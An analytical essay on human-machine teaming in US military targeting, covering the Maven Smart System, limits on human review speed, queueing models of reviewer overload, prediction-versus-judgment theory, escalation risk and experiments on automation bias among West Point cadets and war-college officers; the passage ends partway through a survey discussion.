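# Human-machine teaming and the speed of machine data analysis in military decision-making

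## How military decisions are made and where machines enter

Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and software that respond to each other as they work. In armed forces, it takes place mostly in command and control, which comprises the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. Software used there now sorts sensor data, proposes targets and drafts plans faster than a military staff can read the results.

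Officers often describe command as a repeating cycle of observing what is happening, interpreting it, deciding and acting. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd named this cycle the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide, act. A decision support system is software that assists a person in this cycle by analysing data and suggesting options, which the person may accept, change or reject. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees. Developers wrote the rules for these by hand, whereas machine learning programs extract patterns from large numbers of examples. Both kinds of system are used at the same stages of the loop. They turn raw intelligence into a picture of the situation (observe and orient), then generate and rank courses of action, which are worked-out options for what a force could do (decide).

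How far to trust such a system depends heavily on what it is used for. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) sort the available products into those for situational awareness, for planning and execution, and for prediction, and they are most sceptical about prediction. A missile's point of impact can be calculated from physics, but predicting an enemy's next move requires tactical and operational models that go beyond physics, and few of these have ever been adequately validated.

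### One strike, step by step

Targeting is the process of choosing and ranking things to attack and matching a response to each. US doctrine divides it into deliberate and dynamic targeting, depending on the time available. In deliberate targeting, staffs plan ahead. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* allows 72 to 96 hours to build the order for one 24-hour period of operations, and an air headquarters usually has about five such orders in progress at once, at different stages. In dynamic targeting, a target turns up too late for the day's order, and staff may have to do the same work in minutes. Air Force staff then go through six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which they call the kill chain.

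In a hypothetical case, a drone over farmland films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. The truck has stopped beside some houses.

Before a drone takes off, intelligence staff called collection managers decide where its sensors will look, based on the commander's priorities. The handling of the data that comes back has changed most. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes including printouts from terminals in different places, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for fusing intelligence and managing targets, puts the feeds on one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

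Detection once required an analyst to watch the video feed, notice a truck and type the sighting into a spreadsheet. Now a computer-vision model, a program trained to recognise objects in images, scans the feed and draws a yellow box around the truck on the analyst's screen.

The box is a guess, and somebody still has to identify the object. Staff turn more sensors on it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. They want to know whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle it is and, where they can tell, what its crew intends. Maven's models supply a label and a human analyst validates it. CSIS describes that validation as quick and straightforward, but that does not show how carefully people do it when boxes come in by the hundred.

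The next step is target nomination, a proposal that an object or place be considered for attack. For planned strikes under the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the manual for all the US services, analysts build an electronic folder on the target. Intelligence agencies may vet the target if the commander sees a high risk of misidentifying it. A board then validates it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when forces may fire. Component commanders and other bodies nominate targets from the resulting lists. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The truck leaves no time for a board, so the duty team in the operations centre does a shortened version of this process. The manual requires the same general standard of rigour but accepts that the team may know less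 about the target. Software is now used in this step too. A Maven user can select a machine-detected object on the screen as a target, and a former technical chief of the programme has described language models that process thousands of detections and identify patterns over time.

Specialists called targeteers match the truck to a weapon, working out what type would produce the desired effect and how many it would take. They used computers for this long before machine learning, and standard programs estimate damage from factors such as the target's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall. A newer tool, a recommendation algorithm, ranks the available aircraft and other strike assets, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel.

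Because of the houses, two more people are involved. A certified analyst uses a mandatory software tool to estimate the likely harm to civilians and buildings, and a judge advocate (a military lawyer) advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but neither decides whether to strike. The Department of Defense also does not allow such a strike to be decided by a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone, so a low casualty estimate is not enough to authorise it. Palantir, the company that builds Maven, lists six baseline capabilities for it. Legal review of strikes is not among them, though the list is not exhaustive.

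The strike then needs approval. For planned strikes, the joint force commander approves a prioritised list of targets. For the truck, the commander may have delegated authority to the director of the air operations centre or the head of its combat operations division. The most sensitive cases go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Software has not taken over approval, but it has greatly shortened the process between detecting a target and ordering a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move a target through "about eight or nine systems" between identifying it and acting on it, and that they now use one.

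After a strike, analysts use new sensor data to compare the result with the intended effect, and recommend a second strike if they think one is needed. The Air Force warns that this assessment may lag behind the rest of the cycle because it needs its own collection and analysis. A Maven user can watch the aftermath through the same feeds, but an image of a burning truck does not establish what the truck was carrying.

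Software is used most in the early steps of the process and least in the legal check and the approval. The tradeoff between speed and care predates this software. In its manual, the U.S. Air Force accepts that a compressed decision cycle leaves less time for coordination, and it lists friendly fire, harm to non-combatants and redundant attacks among the risks to weigh. It also warns that staff absorbed in the daily routine can fall into "blind target servicing", hitting what is on the list without asking why.

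### Approving, supervising and autonomous weapons

A person "in the loop" must approve each action before it happens. A person "on the loop" supervises, and can stop, a system that acts by itself. If the person does nothing, no weapon fires under the first arrangement, but the system carries on under the second.

The second kind of supervision suits attacks that come too fast for a person to approve each response. An earlier version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons allowed human-supervised weapons to defend manned bases and vessels against sudden or saturation attacks, such as a salvo of missiles aimed at a ship, but not to select people as targets.

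The current directive, from 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons with a supervisor on the loop, because the supervisor's power to override does not change what the weapon can do unprompted. US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, as the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The Department of Defense asks for a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written in 2026 with another update of the directive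 pending, criticized people for routinely using "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" interchangeably.

Decision support differs from all of these. A program that ranks targets for an officer is not an autonomous weapon under the US definition, because nothing fires until a person gives the order. Probasco and colleagues make a similar distinction and exclude missile guidance and the control of drone swarms, where the software steers the weapon.

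The line is clear enough, but it reveals little about how much deciding the person does. An officer who approves 80 nominations in an hour is in the loop by any definition, but has an average of 45 seconds for each. Wood and colleagues argue that an objection to one type of military AI will often fail against another. For example, critics of autonomous weapons object that no person makes the choice, while a common objection to decision support is that the advice leads a person to choose badly.

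### The overload

Armed forces adopted these systems to strike faster, but also because they had collected far more data than they could look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage.

The most quoted figure comes from the chief technology officer of Maxar Technologies, a satellite imagery company, who told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day's worth of the firm's images. Maxar would therefore need roughly 20,000 to 31,000 analysts to keep up, depending on whether those 85 years include weekends and holidays. The American military's own satellites and drones collect far more. NGA's *Small Satellites Big Data*, a speech from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, estimates that eight million analysts would be needed to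 go by hand through the imagery the agency expected over the following 20 years. Both numbers overstate the real need because they assume that somebody ought to look at every picture, including those of open ocean. Even after a large correction, far more analysts would be needed than could be hired.

A second complaint was about how analysts spent their day. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was founding director of Project Maven, the programme that produced the Maven Smart System, said in March 2026 that before these tools about 97 percent of the time went on gathering data and about 3 percent on analysing it. In Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan said that 80 percent of analysts' time was lost to mundane, administrative tasks around watching video. The two men agree that skilled people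 were spending most of their hours on work that needed little of their skill. But they were counting different things, and both were speaking for a programme they had helped to run, so I would treat neither number as a measurement.

As a modest first remedy, the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, ordered algorithms that would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them. He did so in the programme's founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Cukor hoped that one analyst could then do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Nine years later, the programme's software could take a user from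 a detection to a ranked list of weapons and then to the order to strike.

### Relying on a machine's advice

When a machine analyzes the data first, the result depends on what people do with its answer, and they can trust it too much or too little.

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, software might label a water tanker as a missile launcher. An analyst who would have recognised the tanker on an unmarked image might see the label first and confirm the label.

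Algorithm aversion is the rejection of correct advice from a machine. For example, an analyst sees the software mistake a school bus for a launcher on Monday and dismisses its launcher alerts unread for the rest of the week, including four correct ones.

Calibrated reliance means trusting a system as much as its accuracy on the task warrants. If the software is right 95% of the time over open desert at noon but 60% of the time over a town at dusk, a well-calibrated analyst confirms the desert alerts after a short look and asks for a second sensor over the town.

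The third analyst knows the error rates, which the other two may not. Those rates are hard to establish in war. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a program that finds flooded buildings in aerial photographs. A program trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators can sometimes, but not always, tell that a system has got worse in a new setting. Telling people to trust the machine "appropriately" is therefore not much help unless somebody has tested it under the conditions they face.

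### Three questions

In an interview that Albergotti (2026) introduced in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*, Cukor asked, "Where does the human belong in this process?" This general question breaks down into three more specific ones.

The human-machine interface is the set of displays, controls and procedures through which people see a machine's output and act on it. One question is whether people using it can still catch the machine's errors at the speed it works, and whether any way of presenting the machine's advice helps them do so. Several kinds of evidence are relevant. Theory can show where work must pile up when only one part of a process gets faster. Controlled experiments can isolate how advice affects a decision, though usually with much lower stakes than a strike. Exercises and wargames come closer to real staff work, wartime records show what forces did with the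 systems, and investigations of failures reconstruct single cases in detail.

The organisation also has to make sure that, before a strike, people who know how the model fails talk to people who know what a launcher or a school looks like from above. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that whole organisations can over-rely on a system because it seems easy to use, and may then make decisions hastily or with too few people. The evidence here is mainly case studies and policy documents.

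The last question is whether human judgment is itself secure. US targeting doctrine already lists a person's reasoning patterns, and the ways others could influence that person's will and decisions, among the characteristics of a target. An opponent can study American officers in the same way. Researchers now build cognitive models, which are computer models that predict how people, or a particular person, will perceive, choose or respond. They have also run experiments on how well machines persuade. Those experiments bear on the question, as does the record of cognitive warfare, the effort to change or degrade how an opponent's people think and decide.

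## Theory: why faster analysis makes the human step the limit

Suppose a staff takes 60 minutes to get from detecting a truck to ordering a strike on it. People spend 12 of those minutes confirming what the truck is, weighing the danger to nearby houses and giving the order. Analysis takes the other 48. If a machine does the analysis ten times faster and the human steps take as long as before, the cycle falls to 16.8 minutes, which makes the staff about 3.6 times faster. Even if the machine did the analysis instantly, the cycle would still take 12 minutes, so better software could not make this staff more than five times faster.

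The formula behind the example comes from computing. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors help less and less when part of a program has to run in sequence. If a share h of the cycle is human work and the rest runs s times faster, the cycle as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

which can never exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents. There, the decisions that the agent cannot predict take the place of the part that must run in sequence.

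Human work made up 20% of the old cycle and makes up 71% of the 16.8-minute one. Making the software a hundred times faster instead of ten would save another 4.3 minutes, while halving the human work would save six and require no new software. A commander who wants an even faster cycle therefore has a strong reason to cut the review next, even if no one was reviewing too slowly.

The ceiling follows from arithmetic, but finding h requires timing a real staff. Some of the 12 minutes may be clerical work that software can remove, such as copying a target from one system to another. Other steps are harder to shorten. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* lists three that AI should support but not replace: checking a strike against the rules of engagement, judging whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, and deciding whether military necessity justifies the strike.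 Staff can also work in parallel. If a lawyer reads the file while an analyst estimates the damage, only the longer job adds to the cycle.

Liang adds that the effort of checking grows with the amount of output unless a machine can do the checking, as it can for a formal proof or for code with a good set of tests. In targeting, software can compare coordinates with a no-strike list, but no test run before a strike proves who is inside a house.

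### More targets and the same reviewers

Amdahl's formula assumes that the amount of work stays the same. Liang notes the usual reply, which John Gustafson made in 1988, that people who get more computing power often take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. A military staff can likewise use faster software to find more targets, and its problem is then a queue of targets waiting for human review.

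A hypothetical team of ten reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, has 7,200 minutes in total. That allows 7.2 minutes per nomination if there are 1,000 nominations, and about 1.4 minutes if there are 5,000.

If the team keeps to 7.2 minutes per nomination, it clears 1,000 in the shift and leaves 4,000 waiting. Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, puts the average wait at the backlog divided by the rate at which the team clears it, so a nomination at the back of this queue waits four more shifts, by which time the truck has gone. The next shift adds another 4,000 to the backlog. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where mistakes are serious, includes a proof that such a backlog grows without limit whenever arrivals exceed capacity in the long run.

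The staff could also admit fewer nominations to the queue, in this case one in five. If nominations keep growing and the number of reviewers does not, the admitted share has to keep falling at the same rate. But if a ranking program chooses which 1,000 of the 5,000 the reviewers see, it has done most of the selecting before any person looks. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, warns commanders about this narrowing of options. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) goes further and argues that when agents built on language models fuse the intelligence, human judgment in that part of the process becomes empty, even if a person still makes the final choice of target.

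Published figures for time per target depend on how many teams are assumed to share the decisions. War on the Rocks divided a day by the thousand strikes widely cited for the 2026 war with Iran and got about 86 seconds per decision. That figure is right only if one team makes all the decisions, one after another. Ten teams working in parallel around the clock would have over 14 minutes for each.

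Queues also become slow well before reviewers are busy all the time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models an office in which software drafts the work and people check it. Its formula for the average wait contains the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of time the reviewers are busy. The factor is 1 when they are busy half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. A team that is busy 95% of the time looks efficient but has almost no spare time to absorb extra work or delays.

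Bartolucci and Vivo then work out what a sensible reviewer would do in a long queue. Each minute of checking lowers the chance of missing an error, though by less than the minute before, and it also delays everything else in line. It pays to check an item only if its apparent chance of being wrong is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of delay / (effectiveness of checking × cost of a missed error)

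When the queue is longer, delay does more harm, so a draft needs a higher chance of error to be worth checking. In one worked example, making risky drafts more common while holding everything else constant raised this threshold from about 11% to about 33%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong would be checked in the calmer office but pass unread in the busier one, even though the busier office has more bad drafts.

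The model is a useful warning because it does not assume that anyone is lazy or biased, but its numbers are illustrative and do not come from a military staff. The result also depends on how serious the commander considers a missed error. A commander who considers wrongly striking a house extremely serious keeps the threshold low even on a busy day, and accepts that some real targets will escape.

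In the same model, software relieves an overloaded team only when review time plus the expected time spent repairing missed errors is less than the time the job took by hand. In the main example, a job takes an hour by hand. With AI, each job takes half an hour to review and 15% come back for long repairs, which brings the average to 51 minutes a job. The team saves nine minutes a job, but average waits still get longer unless the team would have been busy more than about 76% of the time working by hand, because the occasional long repair delays every job queued behind it.

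### Wrong nominations that pass review

In an office, a missed error comes back as work. A staff can investigate a wrong strike but cannot redo it, so the errors need a count of their own. The expected number of wrong nominations that pass review is

number of nominations × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss

If 5% of 100 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, one wrong target gets through. If the volume rises to 1,000 nominations with the same error rate, and reviewers catch only half the errors, 25 get through. The higher volume alone would have let ten through, and weaker checking accounts for the other 15. If reviewers still caught only half the errors at the higher volume, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.2% to bring the number back to one.

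The main unknown is how many more errors reviewers miss when they have less time. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with review time. Suppose the ten hypothetical reviewers catch 80% of errors when they have 7.2 minutes, and would catch every error given enough time. On that curve, they catch only about 28% when they have 1.4 minutes. If 5% of nominations are wrong, reviewers let through 10 errors among 1,000 nominations and about 181 among 5,000, so five times the volume produces about 18 times the errors. If reviewers instead spot most errors in the first ten seconds, shortening the review would make them miss few more. The next section covers experiments on whether hurried people rely more on a machine's advice.

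The calculation leaves out several things that could favour the software. Staffs without it also hit wrong targets, so its errors should be compared with those people would have made alone. The larger batch also contains 950 valid targets instead of 95, and a commander may think that justifies the additional errors. Software also improves, and if its error rate drops from 5% to 0.5%, the 25 errors become 2.5.

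However, they become 2.5 only if the reviewers still catch half, and better software may change how the reviewers work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who misjudge how capable an AI system is and adjust their effort accordingly, which changes how well the person and the system perform together. Reviewers may also miss the same errors the software makes, because both rely on the same blurred image. The formula accounts for these effects only if somebody measures the catch rate with that software at that speed.

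### Why cheap prediction may raise the value of judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) that human judgment, so far treated here only as a source of delay, grows more valuable as machines improve. They developed the argument in an academic journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which correspond to the four steps of the OODA loop. Prediction means filling in missing information from what is known, so a program that labels a shape under a tarpaulin as a launcher is making a prediction, even though the launcher is already there. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, for example how much a destroyed launcher matters compared with a wrecked house. Machine learning has made prediction easier. When bread gets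 cheaper, people buy more butter, and Goldfarb and Lindsay likewise expect easier prediction to raise the demand for good data and clear judgment.

How much a machine can do alone depends on whether data are plentiful and whether people can state their judgment in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay give an example of each combination.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment can be stated in advance** | Machines do better: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
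| **Judgment is difficult** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

War on the Rocks describes a difficult decision. Intelligence staff have located an enemy commander, and a strike would be lawful. But he is close to a site of great cultural importance, is in secret talks with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and is about to leave. A program that identifies him with 99.9% confidence instead of 95% does not make the decision easier.

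Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces to become more complicated as a result. When a commander can write down in advance what to do, one judgment covers thousands of cases and authority moves to the top. Otherwise, every new prediction needs a fresh judgment, often from junior people, who have to understand both the local politics and the weaknesses of the data. More people then have a say, and they have to coordinate. When armed forces in the past mechanised movement and firepower, and later the collection of information, they needed more human work elsewhere each time. The unwatched drone video described in the previous section is an example. When judgment spreads through an organisation, it also gets harder to find the person who is responsible.

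An enemy can also attack whatever the AI depends on. It can feed false data to the sensors, adopt tactics that do not appear in the training data, or put its launchers where a strike would cause outrage. It can also try to divide an alliance over its war aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think that AI may make wars longer and less decisive. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, they predicted "more delays and confusion" where others expected faster operations.

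The weak point in the argument is that judgment does not become more plentiful just because it becomes more valuable. When machines make prediction easier, a commander can train more reviewers or give the same ten reviewers five times as many targets. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models the better outcome. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker spends more time on the rest and does them better. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and has more time for hard diagnoses. An analyst who no longer types sightings into a spreadsheet could likewise look longer at the truck, provided the staff does not use the saved time to add more targets. The commander decides how that time is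 used, and theory cannot predict the decision.

The conclusions from Goldfarb's models with other economists are also more guarded than the claim about war. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgment and lowers it for others, and that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019), they concluded that prediction and judgment support each other only as long as judgment is not too difficult, and Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves say that judgment is most difficult in war.

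Machines may also learn to imitate some human judgment. In the interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb granted that judgment sometimes becomes predictable, but said that goals and values are hard to codify because they are often unstated and unstable. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, likewise expects AI to help with planning and short-term forecasts but not to be reliable for judgment. It is an empirical question how much of the judgment in targeting can be codified, and the answer from 2020 may not hold for the models of 2026.

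### Whether competition will push people out

The opposing view is that rivalry will force armed forces to remove the human step, however valuable it is. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, presents the argument that the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person sits at the "decide" step. An opponent may not accept that limit, and would act many times faster if it let machines run the whole loop.

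The article also argues that a reviewer can verify the machine's result only by redoing its work, which loses most of the time the machine saved. If the reviewer does not redo the work, the review adds delay without adding safety.

The evidence in the article comes mainly from cyber defence. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. A defender who waits for someone to approve each repair may well be attacked before the repair is made. But a defender can usually undo a bad patch, and the article treats lethal strikes as a much harder case. For those, it recommends slowing the system or narrowing its scope until people can meaningfully review its decisions, or else admitting that the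 system is autonomous and controlling it accordingly.

A reviewer can ease this dilemma by checking only something the machine does badly. Somebody who knows the district, for example, may recognise a school in seconds. The Cipher Brief concedes that quick sanity checks catch real errors, though it expects such errors to become rarer. Whether a short check is worth the time depends on how many errors it catches, which also needs to be measured.

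The argument from competition also assumes that opponents will remove people from lethal decisions, that their machines will then work well enough to exploit the speed, and that the seconds they gain will decide battles. The last assumption is plausible for a salvo of missiles aimed at a ship, but much less so for a strike on a building that will still be there the next day.

Lindsay doubted the second premise in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), where he joked that war at machine speed is always ten years away. Machines already nominate targets at that speed, but his older example is still relevant. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned automated missile defense. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it was needed, and that the enemy could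 change its weapons to defeat the programmers' assumptions. Programmers normally repaired military software in the field, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. AI now writes far better code than programmers could in 1985, but the problem of realistic testing remains whoever writes the code.

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) proposes shifting authority among three human roles as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. People would approve actions when law and escalation are at stake, and supervise when tempo matters most. In the third role, "near the loop", they would shape the machine's goals and thresholds throughout.

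That accounts for the differences between a missile salvo and a building better than any fixed rule does. But in a crisis, tempo and the risk of escalation rise together, and they call for opposite responses. Annett does not say which should take priority, or who decides at the time. Moving people further from the individual strike also makes responsibility harder to trace. INSS's *Losing the Loop* predicts that greater autonomy will shift human influence towards design and authorisation, and so spread authority among designers, commanders and operators.

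### What Boyd meant by tempo

People on both sides of this dispute appeal to the OODA loop. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) presents the loop as a way to gain an advantage by sensing, deciding and acting faster, and describes a basic tension between that speed and direct human control.

Boyd treated tempo as relative to the opponent's. A side that completes its cycle sooner changes the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the last change, so the opponent's actions fit the current situation less and less. Once a side is faster than its opponent can match, more speed may therefore add little. If an enemy brigade needs six hours to react, a staff that cuts its cycle from 17 minutes to 12 gains almost nothing and may lose five minutes of checking.

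Boyd also gave orientation, or interpretation, a central place in the loop, because a staff that misreads the situation and acts quickly only makes its mistake sooner. The theory also does not require a fast machine. Modern War Institute's *Shared Understanding at Machine Speed* credits the rapid collapse of Iraq's command network in 1991 to units that understood the plan in the same way and could act without constant coordination. The effect of that shared understanding cannot be separated from those of better aircraft or a weak opponent on the evidence of one campaign, but the example shows that a force can save time by seeking fewer approvals for routine matters as well as by analysing data faster.

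Boyd's theory therefore supports the claim that speed can help when a force is faster than its opponent and understands the situation accurately. It gives no basis for using the number of targets struck per hour to measure who is winning.

### Two sides that both hurry

When two nuclear powers both pursue a faster tempo, each fears losing its forces, or its ability to command them, before it can decide, so each shortens its review or hands more of the response to machines. Both then have less time to check a warning, consult allies or send a message that the other can interpret. A warning that takes ten minutes to disprove is a nuisance to a leader who has half an hour but dangerous to one who has five minutes. Each side would prefer that both slow down, but neither wants to slow down alone.

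CSET describes three ways in which an AI failure could lead to escalation. An attack that uses AI, or interferes with the enemy's AI, could have unintended effects and escalate the conflict by accident. A badly trained or insecure system could give leaders false information, and they could escalate without realising it. Or a government might discover that someone has compromised its systems, fear that it will soon be unable to fight, and escalate deliberately while it still can. In each case, leaders adopted AI to reduce their uncertainty, but it also made them uncertain about when the system would fail.

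Lindsay (2024) argues in *The More Dismal Science* that AI could make war more or less likely. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which two states dispute something such as territory. Because war destroys part of what they are fighting over, both would do better with a settlement, and they fight mainly when they are uncertain about each other's strength, expected losses or resolve. If AI makes one state visibly stronger, its rival may concede without a war. But many uses of AI depend on secrecy and surprise, and a rival cannot concede to strength it does not know about. Machines also spare a state's own soldiers, which makes war more tempting. They can also make threats less convincing, because a government that sends only robots may be unwilling to accept losses.

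The model does not show which of these effects is largest. The argument about haste also depends on the assumption that faster analysis leaves leaders less time to decide, when it could leave them more. Suppose a government has 30 minutes of warning and its analysts use 20 of them, leaving its leader ten minutes to decide. If software cuts the analysis to two minutes, the leader has 28. But if the other side's faster forces also cut the warning to ten minutes, the leader has eight, two fewer than originally.

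## Controlled experiments: how people use machine advice

Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice from a machine, because the experimenter decides in advance which advice will be wrong. In a war, a staff may never learn which of a machine's nominations were wrong. Few of these experiments have tested military personnel, so much of the evidence in this section comes from students, doctors and online volunteers.

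### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military group. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had some university education.

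Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They practised five times with no time limit and found out after each try whether they were right. In the ten timed trials that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. After giving a first answer, they usually received a recommendation and could then keep or change their answer.

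Kahn and colleagues randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. For their main count, they used only the trials with machine advice from the five easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
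|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on machine advice (share of all these trials) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer (estimate for wrong-advice trials only) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the machine was right (share of all these trials) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier trials with machine advice, including those where the machine was right, so nobody could make this mistake. The third row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, wrong advice changed a civilian's answer more than twice as often as a cadet's.

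The 8.3% figure counts only cases in which a cadet changed their answer. It leaves out cadets who had already misidentified the aircraft and whom the machine then wrongly confirmed, so it doesn't measure the share of machine errors that would get past a cadet.

The last row is harder to interpret. The machine was right in about half the trials by design, which would be about 258 of the cadets' 516. The cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those, or nearly nine in ten, probably because most of them had already identified the aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice. They acknowledge, however, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

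The two groups may therefore differ more than the nearly equal percentages suggest. During practice, the civilians did hardly better than chance. If the cadets were also right more often in the timed trials, they needed the machine's help less often, so an equal rate of not switching would mean they accepted a larger share of the help they needed.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was described as a person or a machine hardly mattered to them, and neither description made much difference to the civilians. The cadets' behaviour looks like the beginning of calibrated reliance, although in this experiment the "well-tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others.

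### Why the cadets did better

The design comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to about 9,000 adults, including the 702 in the later comparison. They expected reliance on a machine to rise with knowledge of AI and then fall, because people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, those who know a little would overrate it, and those who know more would recognise its limits.

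The results fit that pattern, though the differences were modest. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The predicted chance of changing an answer on a machine's advice was 20% at the lowest scores, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the highest. People also switched more when the aircraft was harder to see, and less when they had done well in practice. Switching includes taking both good and bad advice, so these figures measure how much people relied on the machine, not how often they were wrong to do so.

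The cadets scored much higher on AI background than the civilians, which would put them past the peak. But when Kahn and colleagues included AI background in the same statistical model as attendance at West Point, background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Neither did trust in AI or practice scores. The cadets' results are therefore weak evidence that teaching officers about AI would help. The experiment does not identify what about the cadets made the difference. It could be military training, the academy's selection of students, or how seriously they took the test.

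Chatbots became familiar in the three years between the samples, which adds to the uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft takes no technical knowledge and that the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that exposure to newer tools explains part of the cadets' higher scores.

The cadets were about 22 years old and had never commanded in war, and only 45% of those invited completed the survey. The experiment also covered only half of automation bias, because the first answer was final in trials without advice and so omissions could not be tested. For a targeting staff, an omission might be missing a launcher that the software did not mark.

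### What officers say they trust

The officers who will decide how to use these systems are older. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them between 36 and 55. These colleges train the officers from whom the services choose their generals and admirals.

Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army uses in a large war against an equally strong opponent, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate each feature's effect on trust separately.

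Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on officers' trust. With ratings converted to a 0-to-1 scale, the highest death toll lowered trust by 0.31 compared with a toll of two or fewer. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between person and machine, and by more when the purpose was a strike. Officers also trusted a manually operated system less than one with shared control. Adoption of the same technology by China, Russia or an ally had no clear effect.

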